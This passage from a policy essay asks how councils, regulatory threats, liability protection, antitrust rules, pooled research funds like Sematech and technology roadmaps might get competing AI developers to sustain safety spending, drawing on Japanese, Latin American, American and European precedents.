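Other scholars have found more bargaining than this suggests. Noble cites Frank Schwartz's work from the 1990s, which treats councils as places where interest groups negotiate, with officials having more influence in some than in others. Richard Samuels used the phrase "reciprocal consent" for a relationship in which ministries and firms can each block the other's more extreme proposals. The computer manufacturers blocked ministry proposals in this way. In chemicals, some ministry plans for replacing coal with oil as a raw material adopted ideas that companies had already proposed. This industry influence counters the charge that officials dominated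 the councils, but it raises the risk of capture.

A council that only ratifies texts drafted by officials could still be useful if its members believed that everyone would act on the result. But such a text mainly shows what the government wants. An AI developer that is unsure of its rivals needs to know how much they intend to spend on safety, and it would learn little about that from a document they had not opposed.

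Reforms have made the Japanese councils more open and more independent. They have published their minutes and papers since 2001. Academics have replaced most of the interest-group representatives on the Industrial Structure Council, and in 2019 the ministry abolished the council's committees for individual industries. But academics cannot commit companies to building factories, so these changes also made the council less suitable for coordinating firms. Much of that work moved to informal groups. In 2018, for example, the ministry convened a business-dominated strategy council for the car industry.

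### The return of the visions

In the 1980s and 1990s the ministry came to regard the age of visions as over, but it published new ones in 2010, 2017 and 2020, when it had few means of influencing firms. Noble finds that its policy tools had shrunk, while its staff, committees and share of the national budget had stayed much the same. The ministry describes domestic investment in this period as sluggish. Deflation and a shrinking population would have discouraged investment anyway, so the visions may have helped a little unnoticed, but there is no sign that they revived investment.

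In 2021 the ministry launched a more active policy through the Industrial Structure Council, this time with substantial funding. METI's *Fourth Report of the Committee on New Direction of Economic and Industrial Policies* (2025) lists ¥20 trillion of planned support for green investment, with about ¥14 trillion already assigned, and at least ¥10 trillion for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030. Between fiscal 2021 and 2023 the government also budgeted about ¥4 trillion for digital projects, including a factory for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and support for Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker.

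The investment target came from business. In December 2022 the head of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, told a forum of ministers and executives that private capital investment could reach ¥100 trillion in fiscal 2027. In April 2023 he raised the figure to ¥115 trillion, and the government adopted it as a joint target. Investment reached a record ¥108 trillion in fiscal 2024, and the government forecast ¥111 trillion for fiscal 2025. In January 2025, expecting to reach the target early, Keidanren set new targets of ¥135 trillion for fiscal 2030 and ¥200 trillion for fiscal 2040.

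METI presents this as proof that targets can be self-reinforcing. Companies and government announce a goal, reach it early and then set a higher one. The council has since added a shared vision of the economy in 2040, in which output reaches ¥975 trillion if investment keeps growing and ¥607 trillion if it stagnates again. METI says the vision is meant to encourage firms and is not an exact forecast.

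The early targets were easy, so meeting them would not prove much. When Keidanren abandoned its figure of ¥100 trillion for fiscal 2027, the government was already forecasting ¥103.5 trillion for fiscal 2023. Getting from ¥108 trillion in fiscal 2024 to ¥115 trillion three years later takes growth of 2.1 per cent a year, and inflation of 2 per cent would account for nearly all of that without any extra machines or buildings. The 2040 target is more demanding, at about 3.9 per cent a year for 16 years. Labour shortages have also given firms another reason to buy machinery. Still, investment was weak when the visions had little money behind them, and it reached a record when a vision was backed by trillions of yen. That resembles the French pattern, in which industries that relied more on public funds kept closer to the plan.

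### What carries over to AI safety

The visions mostly encouraged firms to make products they hoped to sell. A computer manufacturer that believed the 1971 vision expected customers, and one that ignored it risked losing them to a rival. Some AI safety work is similar, because companies that buy AI models want them to be reliable and hard to hijack. A council that forecast growing demand for these qualities might well persuade developers to invest in them sooner.

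Research into whether a model is hiding its aims attracts few customers, and longer testing delays sales. Over-optimistic forecasts led petrochemical firms to build too much because each feared missing out on a growing market. An equally optimistic forecast of safety spending would not cause a developer the same fear, because it would not lose market share by spending less than its rivals on such research. The steel dispute is a closer parallel for this kind of work than the visions, because the steelmakers would have gained if everyone had held back, but Sumitomo saw more to gain from carrying on.

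Pollution control is an even closer parallel to AI safety, because pollution harmed people outside the industry and cost money to prevent. The Industrial Structure Council gave a clean environment a prominent place in its 1971 vision, but the Diet, Japan's parliament, had already adopted pollution controls in 1970. According to RIETI, Japan kept strict legal limits on emissions in the following years rather than relying on voluntary action. The trade ministry's role was partly to restrain the Environment Agency so that the rules would not burden industry too heavily. A safety council attached to a ministry that also promotes AI could come under the same pressure. In the United States, the Commerce Department is responsible for both AI promotion and AI safety.

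## What can take the place of state levers

Japan's trade ministry kept its councils after it lost its strongest controls, but there is little sign that the councils' visions influenced investment again until public money returned. A safety council that cannot compel anyone would need another way to keep its members to an agreed plan. This might be a credible threat of regulation, knowledge that only the state has, matching funds, public comparison with rivals, legal protection for companies that comply, or pressure from insurers, investors and customers. Most of these work only if the state has some power in reserve.

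### Why some Latin American councils worked

Latin American governments have usually had less power over firms than Japan's did in the 1950s, but they have set up many councils with business. Schneider (2013), in *Institutions for Effective Business-Government Collaboration*, a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, identified three features that the useful councils shared. Members exchanged information that mattered; the council had a say over something of value, such as subsidies or tax cuts; and something discouraged members from using the council to win favours for their own firms (rent seeking).

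Chile's productivity forum of the 1990s had a vague brief and no money of its own. It held large annual conferences and could only advise. Business and union representatives were so hostile to each other that the main union federation refused to take part in the 1995 meeting, which did not take place. The forum had good technical staff, but they could not make up for members who had no reason to share information with one another.

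Brazil's car industry did better in the early 1990s. Carmakers, parts suppliers, dealers, unions and ministries negotiated over prices, wages, jobs and taxes in a joint council. Imports were threatening the industry, and the government offered tax cuts in return for price restraint. Most studies credit the council with lower prices and higher sales, and its members went on to discuss productivity. Firms along the supply chain could also monitor one another.

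The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Argentine wine. The province of Mendoza created several forums where growers and officials worked on quality, marketing and skills, and its exports rose quickly. Neighbouring San Juan relied on traditional subsidies without much discussion and did much worse. But Mendoza also had a governor who wanted to be president and growers who faced an immediate crisis, so the forums may not explain the whole difference.

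Councils tended to work better with few members, frequent meetings and competent staff. Members who expect to meet the same people every month have a reason to build a reputation for keeping confidences, whereas the people at a yearly meeting often change from one year to the next. A president's attendance persuades companies that the council matters, but it also suggests that the council may not survive once the president leaves office.

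A council of frontier developers could easily be small and meet often, but its task would be harder than that of several successful councils, which worked mainly on problems like ports and red tape. Schneider points out that firms benefit from such improvements without having to promise anything, whereas changing what firms do takes performance standards, monitoring and a willingness to withdraw support. Schneider also chose mostly successful cases and says that such cases are a small minority of all councils.

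### The threat of a law

A company may spend on safety voluntarily to prevent a law that would cost it more. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) tested this idea with American data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely a state was to regulate. Firms cut their releases faster in states where more people belonged to such groups. Those firms may also have been responding to local customers and neighbours, so the study cannot completely isolate the effect of the fear of legislation.

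Online privacy shows how companies can answer a threat of legislation with little effort. In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that only 14 per cent of commercial websites had any notice about how they used personal information, and its chairman proposed legislation if the industry did not improve. By 2000, 88 per cent of sites had some kind of privacy statement, but only 20 per cent of those collecting personal data followed, even in part, all four practices that the commission wanted. The commission then asked Congress for a law, but a new chairman dropped the request in 2001.

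A threat to regulate a whole industry also encourages free-riding. Suppose a law would cost each of five developers $300 million a year, and each developer thinks the law has a 40 per cent chance of passing. If all five join a voluntary programme that costs them $60 million each, the chance falls to 10 per cent, which cuts each developer's expected costs from the law by $90 million. But if each company's participation lowers the chance by six percentage points, a company that stays out saves $60 million and adds only $18 million to its expected costs from the law. The threat is more effective if the law would exempt members of the programme, because it then acts like the penalty that can turn free-riding into an assurance problem.

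American developers face a more believable threat of federal regulation than they did a year ago. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. To enact a law, they still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

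The size of the penalty also matters. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a proposed fine of $1 million per violation. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs averaged about $1 million every half hour in the first half of 2026. Such a fine would worry a developer only if violations multiplied or the publicity did more damage than the fine.

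### What only the state can supply

A government can also offer companies something they want, such as its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) told the White House that this knowledge does not exist anywhere else. A developer that wants to know whether its model could really help someone build a weapon therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

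Developers need government help to protect model weights from the most capable foreign states. In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could reach the third of RAND's five security levels in about a year and the fourth in two to three years with their own money. The fifth, which is meant to stop the most capable states, would take at least five years and require government help. Only the state can run classified sites, for example, or provide counterintelligence against foreign spies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that American companies may not discriminate against non-citizens in hiring, even for security reasons, unless the government requires it.

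These resources make good inducements but poor penalties. Withholding warnings about foreign hackers from a developer that had cut its safety spending would make it easier for those hackers to steal its model. The developer knows this, so it has little reason to believe a threat to withhold them. A government can more credibly threaten to withhold extras, such as secure computing space or a place in a joint research project.

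Matching funds lower the price of safety work for companies. If the government adds a dollar for every dollar a company spends, the company gets twice as much work for its money. The main risk is that a company claims the grant for work it would have done anyway. Paying only for increases over the previous year reduces this problem, though a company can then cut its spending one year to earn a larger grant the next. Gekker and colleagues also suggest tax incentives and government contracts tied to verified levels of security. They argue that the benefits of the strongest protection go mostly to society, so companies should not bear most of the cost.

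Current budgets are far too small for general matching. The US government's AI testing institute gets $10 million a year, about a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in six months. Even Chile's innovation council, which Schneider counts as a partial success, helped direct up to $200 million a year in mining royalties. Its business members persuaded the scientists to support more applied projects, but the next government opposed targeting particular industries and so largely suspended the council.

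Electricity might be worth more to a developer than a grant. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) examines models that companies use internally before releasing them, or without ever doing so. It suggests that companies could tell the government about these models in exchange for access to energy and better security. It also recommends that each company have an internal board to oversee such use. The exchange is attractive because each side has something the other cannot easily get. But the White House is already promoting faster permits for data centres without asking for safety commitments in return, and it will find it hard to obtain those commitments later in exchange for something companies already have.

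### Disclosure, insurers and investors

Public comparison can change behaviour without a fine. From 1989 the American government published how much of certain toxic chemicals each large plant released. Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the figures came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

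Safety spending would be harder to use in this way. Investors want toxic releases to fall because high releases suggest lawsuits and clean-up costs. Safety spending is a cost today, with a return that Anthropic's own draft prospectus described as unclear, so investors might even reward a company for spending less than its rivals. Employees and customers may judge differently, but they would need comparable figures.

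Publishing an average can also discourage those above it. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) told Californian households how much energy their neighbours used. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more. The researchers prevented this increase by adding a smiling face to the light users' notes. That remedy is unlikely to sway a finance chief, so instead of an average, a council might do better to publish a minimum and the names of those above it.

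Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents. They can charge a careless company more, inspect its work or refuse to cover it, and nuclear insurers have long done all three. But insurers need a record of past losses to set prices, and there is none for catastrophes caused by AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI losses from company policies. An insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to inspect companies for it. Insurance also covers only what a company might have to pay, and no developer could pay for the worst disasters.

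### Protection for companies that comply

Governments can reward compliance by limiting a company's legal liability. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect a developer from some claims over disasters if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill covers events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

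Few developers would spend much to earn liability protection if courts would rarely hold them responsible anyway. If the conditions are easy to meet, companies could get the protection just by publishing a document, and injured people would lose their claims. A council could reduce that danger by tying protection to verified results, such as an outside test of a company's security.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, raised a related problem in a June 2026 markup of OpenAI's proposed federal framework. The framework would require government testing before release, but the testers could not block a model, and a company could release it if the testers missed a deadline. Testing would therefore constrain developers only as far as the testing agency had the staff to keep up. The institute saw liability for severe harm as the backstop, with no blanket exemption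 for developers.

### What competitors may agree

Competition law limits what a council can do to reassure its members. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects, but they judge most genuine collaborations under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, it is much safer legally for developers to invest together in safety research, while each decides its own timetable, than to agree to slow down together, which a court could treat as a ban on output.

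A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The involvement of officials may not protect companies either. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Court held that this gave them no immunity.

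| What developers agree to do | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks, jailbreaks and accidents | Usually lawful if they leave out prices, costs and business plans |
| Run a joint research project | Rule of reason |
| Give past spending figures to an outsider who publishes totals | Fairly low risk, but harder with so few companies |
| Set a common minimum for safety spending | Uncertain |
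| Limit training or fix release dates | High risk without an exemption |

The status of a common minimum for safety investment is uncertain because each company could still release what it liked, but rivals would be deciding together something they normally decide alone. If the minimum were a share of research spending, a company could also meet it by cutting capability research, which would look more like a limit on output.

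The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gives joint research some antitrust protection by guaranteeing that courts will apply the rule of reason. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing also face only actual damages in private lawsuits, instead of the usual triple damages. Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004, though the 2004 change did not protect companies merely for taking part in such bodies. The Act excludes exchanges of cost information that a joint project does not reasonably need and, generally, agreements about research that partners do outside the project. It would therefore cover a shared interpretability laboratory but probably not a promise by each developer to spend more in its own.

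European rules make a similar distinction. A regulation in force since July 2023 exempts joint research from the EU's ban on restrictive agreements if it meets certain conditions, including that all partners have access to the results. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent. The leading developers together would probably exceed that, so they would have to show that their particular project did more good than harm.

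The European Commission has allowed some agreements on environmental performance and penalised others. In 1999 it allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop producing their least efficient models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The carmakers had met to discuss technical questions and ended up agreeing not to compete to clean exhaust better than the law required. A safety council would need to make sure that a shared minimum standard did not similarly keep companies from competing to exceed it.

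American companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. Just Security reports that company lawyers' worries still keep researchers from contacting their counterparts at other developers. OpenAI, however, said in September that it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

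Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a special antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Justice Department is considering guidance instead. A 2014 policy statement on sharing technical information about cyber threats is one model, but it does not cover release dates or training budgets. Most of the competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also preferred guidance to an exemption. However, guidance does not bind private parties, who could still sue.

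Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a narrow exemption in July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about defined dangers, including weapons, theft by foreign states and loss of control over a model. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first told the Justice Department the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The government could still sue to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the danger overall.

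The bill's information-sharing part does not cover exchanges of "price or cost information". A safety budget is arguably a cost, so developers might have clearer protection for jointly delaying a model than for telling one another what they spend on safety. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a place for an exemption in the annual defence bill (Ashley Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but congressional leaders had still not released that bill's final text in early December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

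Competition law conflicts with the purpose of a council. American agencies long treated surveys of competitors' costs as safe if an outsider ran them, the data were at least three months old, five or more firms contributed, and none supplied over a quarter of any figure. The agencies dropped that rule in 2023, but lawyers still know it well. Old totals that hide each firm's share do little to help a developer judge whether a particular rival will keep its word. The simplest solution is for each company to decide independently to publish audited figures for the past year. Promises about next year are more useful but also riskier.

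### Close contact and capture

A council needs close contact with developers to be well informed, but that contact can also lead to capture. Officials depend on developers for information about unreleased models, and developers are more candid in private, over many meetings, with people they trust. But private meetings also let companies choose what officials hear, and outsiders cannot check it. Over time, officials may come to see safety as the industry does.

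Peter Evans argued in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), which compares the computer industries of Brazil, India and Korea, that government works best when officials are close to industry but independent of it. Officials are independent, in his sense, when they belong to a professional civil service that recruits on merit and offers long careers, so that they do not need favours from the firms they deal with. Korea came closest to this combination. Brazil's officials had too little independence and too few ties with the industry. Schneider objects that Evans did not examine in much detail which councils or other arrangements produce such ties.

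The United States does poorly on this test. Schneider notes that presidents appoint almost everyone in the top three or four levels of its ministries. These officials often leave within a few years, and AI developers are obvious future employers. Technical staff at the government's AI testing institute come closer to Evans's ideal, but the administration plans to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, which would bring them nearer to politics.

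Giving a council something to hand out makes rent seeking worse. Chile's productivity forum avoided the problem because it had no favours to give. A council that influenced contracts, power supplies or legal protection would be much more likely to keep its members, but they would also have much more reason to try to control it. Even if the council had no money to give, large developers might push for safety rules that they already meet and a newcomer could not afford.

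Critics usually propose adding unions or campaigners to the council, publishing its papers and bringing in outside monitors. Schneider finds that these remedies can make members less candid, and that supposedly independent monitors in Latin America have a patchy record because politicians and firms can manipulate or ignore them. Members may watch one another more effectively if a favour for one comes at the expense of the rest. In Turkey, a textile association allocated export quotas in front of its members, which made it hard for a firm to get more than its share. AI developers would notice if a rival won an unfair contract, but they would have no such reason to object to a weak standard that suited them all.

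A second set of officials can help offset leniency in the first. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining some banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The state supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the study found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained their leniency. An agency whose ministry also promotes AI might be lenient for similar reasons, so a council could have a different agency check its figures.

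Outside experts may have conflicts of interest too. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the paper's recommendations. The three disclosed this, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for signs of bias.

The best evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat in India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those chosen by factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited went on to pollute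 less.

Dario Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with much the same access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its rivals, according to Holland & Knight. But if each developer picks its own evaluator, the arrangement will share a weakness of the old system in Gujarat. A council could assign evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund, although so few organisations can do this work that a developer would soon get the same ones again.

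## Pooled research funds, technical roadmaps and levies

A common fund could pay for safety research as well as for evaluators. Developers would pay in, experts would choose the projects, and everyone could use the results. But a developer that gives $10 million to the fund could cut its own safety budget by the same amount, leaving total safety spending unchanged.

### How much of the money is new

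For a research fund, additionality is the fraction of its spending that is new:

A = (T₁ − T₀) / F

Here F is what the fund spends in a year, T₁ is what the fund and its contributors together spend on research that year, and T₀ is what the contributors would have spent without the fund. Suppose a government and a group of developers each put $10 million into a fund, and the developers then cut their own research spending by $14 million. Total spending rises by $6 million, so A is 0.3. An A of 1 means that everything the fund spends is new, and a negative A means that total spending has fallen.

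Economists can't observe T₀, so they estimate it by comparing contributors with similar firms that stayed out, or by looking at what happens when a fund starts or stops. The fraction also doesn't measure what the money buys. For example, five companies that each run the same experiment spend five times as much as a fund that runs it once, but they may learn little more.

### Sematech and its change of aim

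Sematech, the American chipmaking consortium, is one of the pooled funds that economists have studied most closely. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in August 1987, when Japanese firms were taking over the world market and the Defense Department feared depending on foreign chips. The department contributed up to $100 million a year, about half the budget, and the members had to match it. By the mid-1990s, federal contributions had reached $690 million, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control*.

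Each member owed 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2 per cent, and one with $3 billion paid 0.5 per cent. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that executives at smaller firms said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year.

The government let Sematech's members run it. According to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, the government gave grants without fixed technical targets, and its representative on the board had no vote. Members lent the consortium about 220 engineers for 6 to 30 months each. These engineers brought their companies' methods to Sematech and took the results back to their employers.

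At first, Sematech planned to develop manufacturing processes on its own production line. But chipmakers competed on their processes and did not want to reveal them. They were less secretive about their machines, which they all bought from the same suppliers, and American suppliers were falling behind Japanese ones. So the consortium began paying suppliers to develop better equipment. Its spending on these projects rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half its budget.

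LSI Logic and Micron left Sematech in 1992 and Harris left in 1993, complaining that it had turned from developing advanced processes to handing out cash to equipment companies. Sematech also made one of its largest investments, $75 million, in GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits on silicon, but GCA closed anyway.

Some of Sematech's other work needed no large research budget. In what it called blind benchmarking, members submitted about 50 measures of their factories' performance, and each could recognise only its own figures in the results. One company discovered that it paid more for electricity than any other member and negotiated a lower price. A safety council could compare testing costs or response times in the same way, though with only five or six developers, members could easily guess whose figures were whose.

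Federal funding ended in 1996 by agreement between the government and the members. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that the members then paid more than they had before. They evidently thought the consortium was worth its cost. But companies willing to pay the whole bill in 1997 might have paid more of it earlier, which raises a doubt about the subsidy.

### What happened to the members' own research

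Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what Sematech did for its members. Under the commitment hypothesis, Sematech got companies to pay for research they would otherwise have left to others because much of the benefit would go to rivals, so total research spending should rise. Under the sharing hypothesis, members stopped paying separately for the same work, so spending should fall.

Irwin and Klenow compared research spending between 1970 and 1993 at 71 American semiconductor firms, six of which had belonged to Sematech. Before 1988, these six spent an average of 10.5 per cent of sales on research, against 7.4 per cent at the other firms. From 1988 the averages were 11.4 and 11.3 per cent, so research spending as a share of sales had grown much more slowly at the member firms. Irwin and Klenow then allowed for each firm's age, its usual level of research, its spending the year before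 and conditions in the industry that year. They estimated that membership lowered research spending, including Sematech dues, by about 1.4 per cent of sales, or some $300 million in 1991.

The members spent $300 million less and the government added $100 million, so total research was about $200 million lower than it would have been without Sematech. Sematech's budget was also about $200 million, which makes additionality, A, roughly −1. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 past and present members about their spending, but only five replied. Three said their dues had come out of an unchanged research budget, two said they had been able to spend less, and none reported spending more.

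A fall in members' research spending can be a sign that the joint research was useful, because they would have had no reason to cut their own research if Sematech's work had been worthless. Suppose all 14 members are the same size. Each pays 1 per cent of its sales and the government matches it, so Sematech's budget equals 28 per cent of one member's sales. Let θ be the value to one member of a dollar spent by Sematech, measured in dollars of its own research. The member can then cut its own research by 28θ per cent of sales and know as much as before. After paying its dues, it saves 28θ − 1 per cent of sales. A saving of 1.4 per cent implies that θ is about 0.086. Each dollar spent by Sematech therefore replaced less than nine cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14, and the members together paid 50 cents of that dollar.

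The same reasoning implies that members' profits should have risen by the amount they saved, 1.4 per cent of sales. Irwin and Klenow estimate that profits rose by 5 to 7 per cent of sales relative to other firms. That is too much for shared research to explain, so the members probably differed from the other firms in ways the comparison missed. The members had also chosen to join and were among the largest companies in the industry.

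When Flamm and Wang reanalysed the data, they could not reproduce many of the published results, and one estimate of the fall in research spending almost disappeared. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make or design semiconductors. Flamm and Wang removed unsuitable firms, added others and extended the period to 1998. Most of their estimates still pointed to a fall in members' research spending, but its size varied greatly and the margins of error were wide. The evidence that Sematech lowered its members' research spending is therefore weak, and there is no good evidence that Sematech raised it.

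They also objected to the theory because shared research can lead companies to do more of their own. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary research before they can start a $50 million project that would earn $100 million. Alone, each would spend $110 million to earn $100 million, so neither begins. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and makes a profit, and total research rises from nothing to $160 million. The effect on total research depends on whether joint research replaces companies' own work or makes it more worthwhile.

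### Why the same fall would be worse news for AI safety

Chipmakers wanted better factories and lost nothing by getting them for less money. If a safety fund had the same effect on AI developers, and each cut its own safety spending by more than it paid in, the harm, if any, would depend on what they cut.

Developers that pay into a pooled research fund might cut their own safety spending in response. Little would be lost if the cuts only ended duplicate work, such as five developers each building the same test for biological-weapons knowledge. But much safety spending protects one company's systems. A fund cannot secure a developer's model weights or monitor its agents, and a finding about one company's model may not hold for another's. A developer that cut this kind of work would be less safe, even if the fund's research were excellent.

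Duplication is also worth more in safety research than in chipmaking. An engineer who copies another company's process soon finds out whether it works by testing the chips. A method for detecting whether a model is hiding its aims might appear to work and still miss the cases that matter, so it is worth paying a second team to work on the problem independently, even if the two teams seem to be doing the same job.

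Chipmakers could put the savings from pooled research into better products, which was what the government wanted. AI developers could do the same, but their products would become more capable while the shortfall in safety spending remained. A fund could prevent some of this by requiring members to keep their own safety spending at the previous year's level, but it would need audited figures that developers do not yet publish.

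A fund would still be useful for producing knowledge that every developer needs and none has. *Sematech* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes a similar mix in chipmaking, where most of what a company learns about production stays inside it but a significant fraction reaches other firms. The case for public funding is strongest for the knowledge that spreads. In AI, this would include ways to measure risk and to check that an evaluation works.

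### Research partners who are also rivals

Sematech was one of many such ventures. American firms formed 575 research joint ventures between 1985 and 1994, according to *Collaborative R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. Economists have since studied how the pattern of partnerships in an industry affects what each firm spends.

In *R&D Networks* (2001), Sanjeev Goyal and José Luis Moraga-González modeled firms that form research partnerships in pairs and use each other's discoveries to lower production costs. A firm with more partners does more research if the partners sell in separate markets, but less if they sell the same product to the same customers, because each discovery then also helps a competitor. The model suggests that close rivals may form more partnerships than is good for the industry as a whole. Michael König, Xiaodong Liu and Yves Zenou later estimated a related model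 from company records and found both effects, but the benefit from partners' research was larger than the loss from helping rivals.

Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, so the model predicts that sharing would weaken their incentive to do research. The effect should be strongest for research that also improves the product, such as training an AI system to follow instructions. It should be weaker for research on preventing theft by foreign states, because a developer loses few sales when its rivals are better protected too.

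The Japanese evidence is more encouraging than the American. In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998), Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara found that companies in government-sponsored consortia often spent more on research and got more patents from it. They attributed part of the gain to knowledge passing between members. But these companies had again chosen to take part, and the trade ministry may have invited those whose research was already growing.

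*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) counted members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the project. Consortia did better when their members had more to learn from one another and when they concentrated on basic research. They seemed to do somewhat worse when members competed directly, but the evidence was weaker. In Sakakibara's 1997 survey of participating companies, most did not regard the consortia as critical to their competitive position, and they valued the training of researchers more than any product.

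An AI safety consortium would have the advantages of doing basic research and having plenty of useful knowledge to exchange, but its members would be direct competitors. Universities and testing firms might therefore be better partners for a developer than another developer, and a fund that pays outsiders avoids some of the problem of competitors working together.

### How a roadmap kept suppliers in step

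A chip factory needs dozens of kinds of machine and material at once. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use without a matching light-sensitive coating, and suppliers may need five years or more to develop either. Suppliers have to wait for their money if they are ready too early and lose the sale if they are late.

In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, published a roadmap covering the next 15 years. For each generation of chips, it gave an expected date, the width of the finest lines and what each type of equipment would have to do. Chipmakers had drawn up such plans before, and Sematech had grown out of planning workshops. By the end of the decade industry groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

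No supplier signed a contract to meet the dates. A coatings maker worked towards 1998 because it expected the makers of printing machines to be ready by then, and they worked towards that year for the same reason. French planners had hoped to coordinate a whole economy through the same mechanism, which here coordinated one industry's technology.

Suppliers had several reasons to believe the roadmap. Engineers from the companies that would buy the equipment helped write it. The industry had been shrinking its circuits at a fairly steady rate since the 1960s, and the forecast continued that trend. Later editions marked in red every requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet, which showed suppliers where research was most needed and made the other dates more credible. New editions came out on a regular timetable, so a change of date did not look like panic. Above all, everyone knew that a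 chipmaker that fell behind expected to lose customers.

Chipmakers also used the roadmap as a schedule to beat. In 1992 Sematech had aimed to shorten the time between chip generations, and in the late 1990s it fell from about three years to two. Since each generation roughly doubles the number of components that fit in a given area, the shorter cycle means a 64-fold increase over 12 years instead of a 16-fold one. Progress sped up throughout the industry, with memory chips and microprocessors improving fastest, according to *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*. Competition between chipmakers would also have sped up progress, so it is hard to say how much the roadmap contributed.

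Suppliers sometimes lost money by trusting the roadmap's dates. In the mid-1990s equipment makers spent heavily on machines for larger silicon wafers, 300 millimetres across. Then demand for chips slumped, and chipmakers put off their orders for years. In 2012, when the industry needed an especially expensive new printing technology, Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped fund it themselves rather than relying on a roadmap. They agreed to pay €1.38 billion towards research at ASML, the Dutch company developing it, and bought shares in the company. By 2016, when the last edition of the international roadmap appeared, only a few companies still made the most advanced chips, and they could deal directly with their suppliers.

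A roadmap for AI safety, like a French-style plan, would probably be most useful to the developers' suppliers, such as testing firms. It would be a less believable guide to what developers will do, because a developer that skips a safety milestone may gain ground on its rivals, whereas a chipmaker that missed a date on the semiconductor roadmap lost ground. There is also no agreed measure of safety comparable to line width for chips. Developers could make the dates more credible by ordering in advance, for instance by paying a deposit to reserve a testing firm's time two years ahead.

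### Letting an industry vote to tax itself

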